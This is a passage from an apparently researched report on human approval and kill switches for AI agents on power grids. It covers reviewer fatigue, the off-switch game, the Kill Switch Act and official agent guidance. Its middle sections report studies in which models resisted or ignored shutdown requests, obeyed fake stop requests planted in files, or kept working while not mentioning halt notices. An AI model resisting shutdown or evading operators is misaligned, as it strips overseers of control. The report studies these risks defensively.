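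Bainbridge concluded that failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

Language-model agents are also too slow to respond to failures like these. The planning work that suits them usually leaves a person time to approve the result, but the number of approvals is a harder problem.

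### Two hundred requests an hour

If a region's agents took 20,000 actions an hour and a person had to spend three minutes on each, the region would need 1,000 operators on duty at all times. If the utility installed a safety gate that passed 99% of the actions and referred the other 1% to people, they would still have 200 requests an hour to review. That is 600 minutes of work, enough to occupy ten operators full-time. Filling ten posts around the clock would take 42 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

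Ten operators is also too few, because it leaves no spare capacity. If a storm doubles the requests for one hour, ten operators finish that hour 200 requests behind and never catch up. Twelve would finish it 160 behind and need another four hours to clear the queue, during which many of the requests would go out of date.

Most of the work would also be pointless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the operators refuse 90% of the dangerous requests and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. These are the results for 100,000 requests, which would take about three weeks to arrive:

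| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe requests | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 refusals (under 2%) are correct. Operators who learn that nearly all their refusals were unnecessary will probably refuse less often. Even before that happens, they approve a dangerous action about every two days.

### How often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

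The 90% in that calculation is generous. The largest recent test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that traditionally asked its user to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, the region's operators would approve 86 of their 100 dangerous requests.

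The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A grid operator who spent three minutes on each request would reach the fiftieth in two and a half hours.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Adding a person as a second check raised that share only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands the automatic check had missed.

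One reason to be careful with these results is that Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, in which the automatic check replaces most of the prompts. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A dispatcher who could black out a city would presumably be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

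Reviewers who take more time still miss many defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the checks provided. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, and could read the code, run it or question the agent. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%.

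Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning sign. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the difference must be time spent fixing the code. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the successes from the failures, so a utility probably couldn't use sensors to tell which dispatchers had stopped paying attention.

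A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, but the pattern fits what people said in earlier interviews for the same project. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said.

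In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the interface for overseeing an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps and shows screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the log showed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

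The team then designed a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A dispatcher could similarly approve a well-argued plan based on a wrong line rating.

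These participants all reviewed code or web searches, so the percentages don't transfer to a control room. Dispatchers have more training and more at stake, but they also work long shifts and see real emergencies far less often than these participants saw errors.

### Attention and skill

Bainbridge predicted most of this in 1983. She argued that designers automate a process because people are slow and unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These are mainly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, which are both harder than the work that was automated.

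Human monitoring fails because people can't stay vigilant for long when they are looking for something that rarely happens. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move round a clock face and reported the occasional double jump. Bainbridge cites his work as evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep this up for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an alarm has to do the monitoring, but this leaves open who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

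Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a failing generator loses 5 MW of output every hour, and a battery agent makes up the difference. The frequency stays normal, so the operator sees nothing unusual. Ten hours later the battery runs out and the region loses 50 MW at once. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual trends and to fail obviously.

Operators who pay attention may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anthropic's testers may have shown this bias, but the experiment can't distinguish it from boredom or indifference. Checking can also make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

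Operators fail at taking over because unused skills fade. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, and operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge also worried that later operators would never have run the plant by hand, as its first supervisors had.

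In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review existing research on automation and argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Direct evidence about AI agents is still thin, and some of the evidence they cite is indirect. For example, in one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity in their brains, but this doesn't show that they became worse at spotting errors.

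Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that people who lose skill would catch fewer errors. Beginners in the programming language caught 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of power grids, the best supervisor for a dispatch agent is someone good at dispatching, a skill people get less chance to practise once they delegate the work.

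Some evidence points the other way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. They may have learned when to step in, which is what a human on the loop is supposed to do. But the number of interruptions doesn't show how many errors they missed.

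### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. In his view, people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them, yet the policies make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt. When such a system does damage, he argues, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the error instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

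The region with 200 requests an hour shows how this could happen on a grid. The supplier can say that a qualified person approved every risky action, and the utility can say the same to its regulator. After a blackout, the log has the name of a dispatcher who had three minutes to decide and had already answered 50 other requests that day. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him making a similar point about existing overseers, who are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

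Human review that catches few dangerous actions still improves safety, as long as nobody relaxes another protection because of it. A reviewer who catches 14 dangerous actions in 100 has prevented 14, and in the UK's testing incident a human reviewer refused an agent's malicious code. But suppose a utility would require a gate that stops 99% of an agent's dangerous actions if there were no human approval, and settles for one that stops 90% when there is. If 1,000 dangerous actions reach the gate, the better gate alone lets 10 through. The weaker gate lets 100 through, and reviewers who catch 13.6% of those still approve 86. The grid is then less safe than it would have been without reviewers, because the utility assumed they would catch more than they did.

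Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it. Such evidence may be easier to gather for a grid than for many of the decisions governments make about people, since engineers can usually calculate whether an action would have overloaded a line. A utility could give its dispatchers dangerous requests in a simulator and measure how many they refuse. It should do this before counting their approval as a safeguard, and so should a regulator whose rules require human oversight.

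### Better interfaces, practice and the power to refuse

People who want to keep human approval have several ways to improve it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' work provides only modest evidence that better interfaces help, but it suggests what an interface should show. They compared three summaries of an agent's work. The summary that listed requirements and assumptions helped people find the most errors, and a flowchart of the process helped them find the fewest. For the dispatch plan on the hot evening, a line reading "assumes the battery's energy is unsold" would have been more useful than a diagram of the agent's reasoning.

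Practice addresses the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that isn't possible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She also noted that the most reliable automation may need the most training, because its operators get the least practice at work. This is expensive, and a utility that bought agents to save on staff may resist it. Operators may be more willing, since Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching it to manual.

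Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Anthropic's results only partly support this, because fresh testers did better than tired ones but still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

A utility could also mix known errors into the queue, so that dangerous requests are common enough to keep reviewers looking. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. The utility might avoid this by telling reviewers that some requests are tests and revealing which ones right after each answer. The tests would also give it a running measure of how many dangerous requests its reviewers catch.

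None of this helps if refusing hurts an operator's career. When 98% of refusals turn out to be needless, a manager who adds up their costs will push for fewer. The utility has to judge each refusal by the information available to the operator at the time, and give operators enough time to examine it.

Asking people less often is the most promising change. Suppose a better gate refers four requests an hour instead of 200, and those four still include every dangerous one. One referred request in 20 would then be dangerous. If operators still refused 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of safe ones, about half of all refusals would be right, and a single operator could spend ten minutes on each request. Anthropic's usage data fits this idea, since users of Claude Code reject 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those plans may be rejected as a matter of taste,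 but users are at least reading them. But nobody would look at the other 196 requests, so a dangerous one that the gate wrongly passed would go straight to the equipment.

### Matching oversight to the task

Sharma and Pursiainen propose matching the form of human oversight to the task. They would leave millisecond balancing to machines, put a human on the loop for steady operation and predictive maintenance, and require human approval for restoring service or reconfiguring a network. In a crisis, they would put a human in command to set the goals and limits. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test any of these pairings.

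Pairing approval with restoration is best supported, because after a blackout operators have hours, the decisions are few and important, and everybody is paying attention. Pairing supervision with maintenance is more doubtful. According to vigilance research, people are worst at watching a stable system in which almost nothing happens, and a repair schedule leaves plenty of time for approval. A utility would do better to have a person approve the schedule once a day than watch the maintenance agent.

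The crisis arrangement works only if people set the limits before the crisis. The Iberian grid collapsed too quickly for anyone to discuss goals. After a collapse, people have time to make the political choices Sharma and Pursiainen have in mind, such as which cities get power first.

For the four-agent grid, this suggests one joint plan for the evening, which a dispatcher approves at five o'clock. The plan would list the sale, the repair and the battery's remaining energy side by side, so the dispatcher could see that the same energy appeared twice. The agents could then make small adjustments within the plan and would need new approval only to depart from it.

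## Kill switches: theory, tests and engineering

If an agent departs from the plan a dispatcher approved, someone has to stop it. A kill switch is any mechanism that lets an authorised party stop, suspend or restrict an AI system while it runs. The agent may ignore an order to stop, and on a power grid even a successful stop can cause a blackout.

### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once it's off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave the switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot wants what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, wait for the human to allow or stop the action, or switch itself off.

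Suppose a battery agent is considering a discharge that is worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its choices have these expected values:

- Switch itself off: 0
- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Defer to an operator who is always right: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the operator allows the discharge if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is best in general if the human decides correctly and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

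Now suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the discharge is good or bad. Deferring is worth 0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10, or 6 − 10e. When e is above 0.4, this is less than the 2 that acting is worth, so the agent does better by acting. More generally, an agent that is at least 50% sure of an action should defer only if the operator is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. An agent that is 99% sure would bypass an operator who errs twice in 100 decisions.

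This is a problem because operators make mistakes. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a grid operator refused bad actions at that rate and also refused 5% of good ones, deferring would be worth 2.2 to the battery agent, barely more than acting. An agent that was 90% sure its action was good would get 7.7 by deferring and 8 by acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring to a human is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the danger as a robot that is too certain of its goal and knows the human is irrational. But an operator most needs to stop an agent that is confident and mistaken, so the game is a poor argument for letting agents decide when to obey, though it is a good one for building agents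 that doubt their own judgement.

A later model, *The Oversight Game* (2025), extends the single choice to a series of choices between acting and asking. In this model, the AI's reason to ask comes from its learned rewards, so a designer could in principle train it to ask.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more pessimistic result. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that preferences can depend on what people ask for. For example, his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Experiments are needed to determine whether an AI model behaves more like the dog or like the agent in the theorem.

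### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

Agents that learn from experience can also learn from being interrupted. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns to do. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows why this property is harder to achieve with several agents.

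In their example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam's in front of Bob's. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose some for driving too close together. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never brakes when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it, even on a snowy road.

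The same could happen with two batteries. Suppose an operator often pauses battery A when it discharges quickly, which reduces both agents' earnings, but never does so when battery B is nearly empty, because the region would lose power. B's agent could then learn to keep its battery nearly empty, even though B itself was never paused.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that interruptions don't distort what agents learn if each agent sees every agent's actions and its learning rule doesn't depend on the interruptions. When agents see only their own actions, interruptions can distort their learning even in very simple games. The remedy is to signal every agent when an interruption occurs, so that they can all exclude that experience from their learning.

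On a grid with several owners, this signal would have to pass between companies. The proofs also assume that agents can observe the whole system, which no company's agent could do on a continental grid. The problem mainly concerns learned controllers, since a language model doesn't normally retrain itself while it works. It could still arise with a language model if the supplier later trained a new version on records that included the interruptions.

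### Whether models stop when told

In the best-known test of shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, according to Thorstad's review of the study.

Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut its resistance to 2%.

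This sensitivity led to a dispute about what the test had measured. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same kind of test. It concluded that the model resisted shutdown because it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and that the resistance vanished when the instructions explicitly gave shutdown priority. Thorstad adds that the original study used only one task, in which continuing did no harm, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions.

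For a dispatcher, an agent that keeps switching equipment because it misunderstood an order is as dangerous as one that does so because it wants to survive. The reason matters more to the engineer who has to fix the agent, because better instructions will solve the problem if ambiguity is the only cause.

A larger test suggests that ambiguity is only part of the cause. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into records of real and simulated programming work and asked seven models to continue. Its 63,000 trials varied the task and the wording and timing of the request. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator, but they failed to comply with 0.8% and 1.4% of requests in two sets of tasks and 3.6% in a third, Terminal-Bench 2.

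The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column covers fake stop requests hidden in files or query results, where the right response was to carry on. In the tests reported in the last two columns, the models had no way to check a signature.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature available | Didn't comply, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
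| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When stop requests were unsigned, the models that obeyed genuine ones most readily also tended to obey fake ones. A utility needs protection both against agents that ignore genuine requests and against agents that obey fake ones. An attacker who could stop its agents by adding a line of text to a weather file would do so during the evening peak.

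Signatures helped a lot but didn't eliminate non-compliance. In the records of real developers' work, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, though these were less than 1% of all requests in that set. In some of these cases, the model failed to comply so that it could finish a nearly complete task. Others seem to have resulted only from confusion, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in that set, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing.

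Wording affected the models' behavior in ways that a single test would not have shown. In the developers' records, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, about three times its average of 6.1% there. A warning that the budget was nearly spent led Kimi to rush to apply its fix. In most non-compliant responses in the other two sets of tasks, the model issued its next command without stating a refusal, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

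These rates come from programming tasks, and each trial tested only one request, so a second request might have worked. But the risk grows with the number of agents. If each agent independently ignores a stop 3.6% of the time, there is a 14% chance that at least one of four agents carries on. With 100 agents, even a rate of 0.8% gives a 55% chance.

### Requests and enforcement

A utility doesn't have to rely on an agent's cooperation to stop it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared asking agents to stop with making them stop. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, received a halt notice while checking a server's health, but finished the job in all 40 trials. They always acknowledged the notice when it came as a message in the conversation, and never mentioned it when it came with the output of a command. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80%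 of its trials.

Munirathinam then added a program outside the model that ended the agent's run as soon as the notice appeared. It worked in all 120 trials with six models, while a request alone worked in 23% of trials on the same task. The perfect score was expected, because the program doesn't depend on the model complying. The result shows that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, is a better place for a stop than the conversation.

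### What the stop has to reach

Ending one agent's run still leaves much of the system working. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that stopping agentic AI is difficult partly because several parties share control, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. On the four-agent grid, the operator would have these options:

| What the operator stops | Who can normally do it | What may carry on |
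|---|---|---|
| The model | Its supplier, or the utility if it hosts the model | Commands already sent, and agents that use other models |
| The harness | The utility or its software vendor | Other copies of the agent |
| The agent's login | The utility | Agents with different logins |
| The gateway that passes commands to equipment | The control room | Trading with neighbours, and equipment following its last command |
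| The equipment | The control room or a crew on site | The agents, which may react to the change |

The gateway is usually the best place to begin, because it stops all the agents' commands at once and doesn't depend on any of them. Closing the trading agent's market login at the same time would prevent new sales. The stop order should travel over a channel that the agents neither use nor manage, since a dispatcher can't rely on a network that a faulty agent has overloaded.

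A kill switch also depends on someone using it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. The escalator had a marked stop button that anyone could press, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee pressed it. He died ten days later. When a dispatcher suspects that an agent is malfunctioning, the emergency is less obvious and stopping the agents costs more than stopping an escalator. A utility should therefore name the person on each shift who may stop the agents without asking a manager.

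Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Among the cases where a stop had been possible, those involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving economic or informational harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that utilities need to build a kill switch before debating who should control it.

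### Safe states and fallback controllers

A safe state is a condition in which equipment does no harm after its controller stops. For an escalator, this is simply standing still. A battery that is supplying 50 MW at seven in the evening, with 100 MWh left, has no such obvious choice:

- If it drops to zero, the region loses 50 MW at once.
- If it holds its last setting, nothing changes for two hours. Then it runs out and the region loses 50 MW, perhaps while everyone is busy with something else.
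- If it follows the grid's frequency, it supplies more when power is short and less when there is too much. It remains useful until it is empty, but it no longer keeps to the trading agent's contracts.

The third choice needs a fallback controller, a simple device that takes over when the agent stops. It should run on fixed rules, measure the frequency itself and work without the agent's model, data or network. Perez also recommends fallbacks that don't depend on AI. A second agent built on the same model would be a poor substitute, because it might share the fault that made the operator stop the first one.

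### When half the team stops

Suppose ten AI agents each control a battery that is supplying 8 MW and can supply at most 10 MW. An operator stops five of the agents, and their batteries drop to zero. The region loses 40 MW, but the other five batteries can add a total of only 10 MW, so it is 30 MW short. Stopping all ten agents with fallback controllers in place would have been safer than stopping five without them.

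A partial stop can also leave agents working from assumptions that are no longer true. If an operator stops the battery agent but forgets the trading agent, the trading agent may keep selling energy that the battery will not deliver. The dispatch agent may treat the battery's lack of response as a fault and try to work around it.

Stopping half the agents is sometimes the right response. If an operator stopped four of the eight battery agents that overcorrected together, the imbalance would shrink from 100 MW to 20 and then to 4 instead of growing. But the operator would have to know that overcorrection was the problem, and nobody may know that in the first minutes of an emergency, so a full stop to tested fallbacks is a better default.

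### Stopping the agents on a running grid

For the four-agent region, an orderly stop might go like this:

1. The dispatcher uses one control that blocks all four agents' commands, closes the trading agent's market login and hands the equipment to its fallback controllers.
2. Staff check meters and equipment logs, which the agents can't edit, to confirm that no further commands are arriving.
3. They phone the neighbouring region to agree on what will happen to energy already sold.
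4. They run the grid from the plan that a dispatcher approved at five o'clock, with more power stations in reserve because people can't adjust as often as the agents did.
5. They save the agents' records before shutting down the models.

The stop doesn't reverse what an agent has already done. If an agent had raised the flow in the five-line city to 85 MW per line, the lines would stay overcommitted until someone reduced the flow. The stop procedure also takes minutes, so it wouldn't help once a cascade as fast as Iberia's had begun.

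Step 4 depends on people who can still run a grid by hand, and that skill fades without use. If dispatchers no longer trust themselves to run the grid through the evening peak, they will hesitate to press the switch, much as Adam hesitated to brake. The manual practice Bainbridge recommended would help with both problems, and a utility could start it on mild days.

Regular practice also reveals broken equipment. Suppose a fallback system develops a hidden fault once every two years on average, and any fault is found and fixed at the next test. With yearly tests, the fallback is broken 21% of the time. Monthly tests cut this to 2%.

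Restarting the agents also needs a plan. They could first return as advisers, then act with approval, and regain further authority only after engineers have found the fault. Perez notes that current provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect restarting.

### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations run shutdown tests before giving agents any access to their systems. In a stand-down drill, staff order the agents to stop, then check that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends that the drill cover agents working together, and cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss what a group can do.

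One check tests whether the model obeys a stop command, and the other tests whether the harness cuts off its access. An agent that obeys but keeps its login has passed only the first, and could resume after a confusing message. If an agent tries to continue but every login is closed, the model has failed its check but the harness has worked. For a grid, loss of access should determine whether the system passes, and any attempt to continue should be a reason to investigate.

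A useful drill would record the grid's frequency and voltage as well as the time until the last command. Operators could run it in a simulator, under heatwave conditions, with the agents partway through a sale and a repair. They would need to repeat it after every significant update.

Passing a few drills proves little, because a team that fails to stop once in every 30 attempts on average still has a 51% chance of passing 20 drills in a row. Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test, which Biyani and colleagues raise as a weakness of existing shutdown tests. A drill that closes the logins is less vulnerable to this, because it doesn't matter what the agent believes.

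### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to have a shutdown capability. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to Anadolu, companies would have to build their own switches and obey orders from the Department of Homeland Security, rather than the government having a single switch for all of them.

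The bill covers an AI system only if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, counting its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt, and the department would update the definitions every year.

Covered companies would need the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. In writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider a graduated scale of measures:

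- slowing the system or restricting access
- disabling a particular capability
- suspending the system or shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

The department would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This clause matters most for a grid, but it only requires the department to think about backups and doesn't itself require anyone to have one.

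The department could issue an emergency order after a covered incident. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

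The bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so companies can look for dangerous behaviour without triggering a shutdown. But the exemption could also exclude the event that prompted the bill, the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists as an open question whether the bill would cover such an incident.

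On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January.

### The dispute over the bill

The sponsors' best evidence comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Lieu argues that Washington had to improvise with a trade tool that had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Supporters quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) add that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

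The episode is also a warning to utilities. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down the public model, and full access didn't return until 1 July, 19 days after the order. A utility whose agents ran on that model would have had 90 minutes to switch to a fallback that could run for almost three weeks. If 20 utilities had used the model, all of them would have had to switch on the same evening. The bill would require the company to notify users of an order, but only "to the extent practicable".

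Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government is very unlikely to be able to use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient instead of competing on safety, and warns that American developers would fall behind foreign ones that the law doesn't reach. He also thinks a government switch over an information system would be extraordinarily dangerous if officials abused it.

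His point about speed is sound for a grid emergency. The department would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult two other parts of the government, and a cascade would be over by then. The point is weaker for slow dangers, such as a flaw that researchers discover in a model many utilities already use. Thierer's worry about a legal minimum resembles Green's objection to human oversight. A utility might relax its own safeguards because it assumed the developer had a switch. The risk of abuse is real, although the bill limits it somewhat by requiring proportionate measures and allowing judicial review.

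The bill also leaves a gap, which neither side mentions in these accounts, when a utility hosts a model on its own equipment. A utility has to do this if it wants its agents to work in a blackout, but the developer then can't easily switch the model off. The utility would need its own switch, and the bill wouldn't cover most utilities because they don't sell AI to others. Contracts might fill part of this gap, since TechTarget reports that some companies already ask their AI vendors for similar powers.

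Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who once led machine-learning ethics at X, supports effective shutdown capabilities but objects to making them the main lesson of the July attack. According to Zee News, she said that talk of a "big off switch" lets the industry avoid a structural problem: agents receive tools and credentials they don't need. Delays in noticing faults support her view. OpenAI's switch was no use during the eight days before its alert, but an agent without the relevant login would have been limited from the start. On the four-agent grid, the maintenance agent could do its job with permission to read sensors and propose repairs. Withholding a login for the breakers would prevent it from opening them without anyone having to intervene.

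## Laws and official guidance, and the gaps they leave

Withholding logins that agents don't need is also central to the official advice on AI agents. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published this advice jointly on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Like a law, it shows what officials want utilities to do, but not whether utilities do it.

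### Guidance from six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories. The grid examples in the table are illustrations.

| Risk | What the agencies mean | Example on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires. | The maintenance agent can open breakers, although it only needs to read sensors. |
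| Design and configuration | The set-up is flawed, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up. | The trading agent keeps selling under a permission that the utility withdrew at noon. |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, such as disabling security updates to maximise uptime. | An agent with a target of fewer alarms raises the alarm thresholds. |
| Structural | Errors spread through connected agents and tools. | A misread solar forecast reaches the dispatch and trading agents. |
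| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action. | After a shortage, every agent's log shows a sensible decision. |

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Hangzhou's text alerts to repair staff would probably qualify, but dispatching a region's power stations would not. The agencies also advise operators to start with clearly defined tasks, widen an agent's access in stages, and narrow it again after failures. They want these decisions based on continuous evaluation, but warn that gaps in current tests can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They set no threshold at which an agent would be ready for riskier work.

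The demands on privilege are more specific. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and the fewest permissions its task allows, need fresh credentials for high-impact actions, and never be able to change its own privileges. OpenAI's agents would not have met the first requirement, because many of them shared one login to the server where they built their message board.

The agencies want operators to monitor agents' tool calls and internal steps as well as their results, using several independent systems. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete one. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, so that an agent can't avoid review by rating its own actions as safe.

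The agencies also ask for ways to return an agent to an earlier version that worked, and they rank reversibility above efficiency. This is good advice, but it is easier for a utility to restore old software than to recharge a battery the agent has drained.

The agencies wrote the guidance for IT environments and refer readers to a separate CISA document on operational technology. Some of the advice suits an office better than a power grid. The agencies recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the problem to a person, which could be dangerous if the agent is managing 50 MW of supply at the evening peak and has no fallback controller. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, which adds little protection if the agents share a model.

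The guidance isn't binding. The agencies make recommendations, disclaim liability for anyone who relies on them, and set no penalty for ignoring them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds companies. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Financial markets aren't on this list, and aviation mostly falls under separate safety law.

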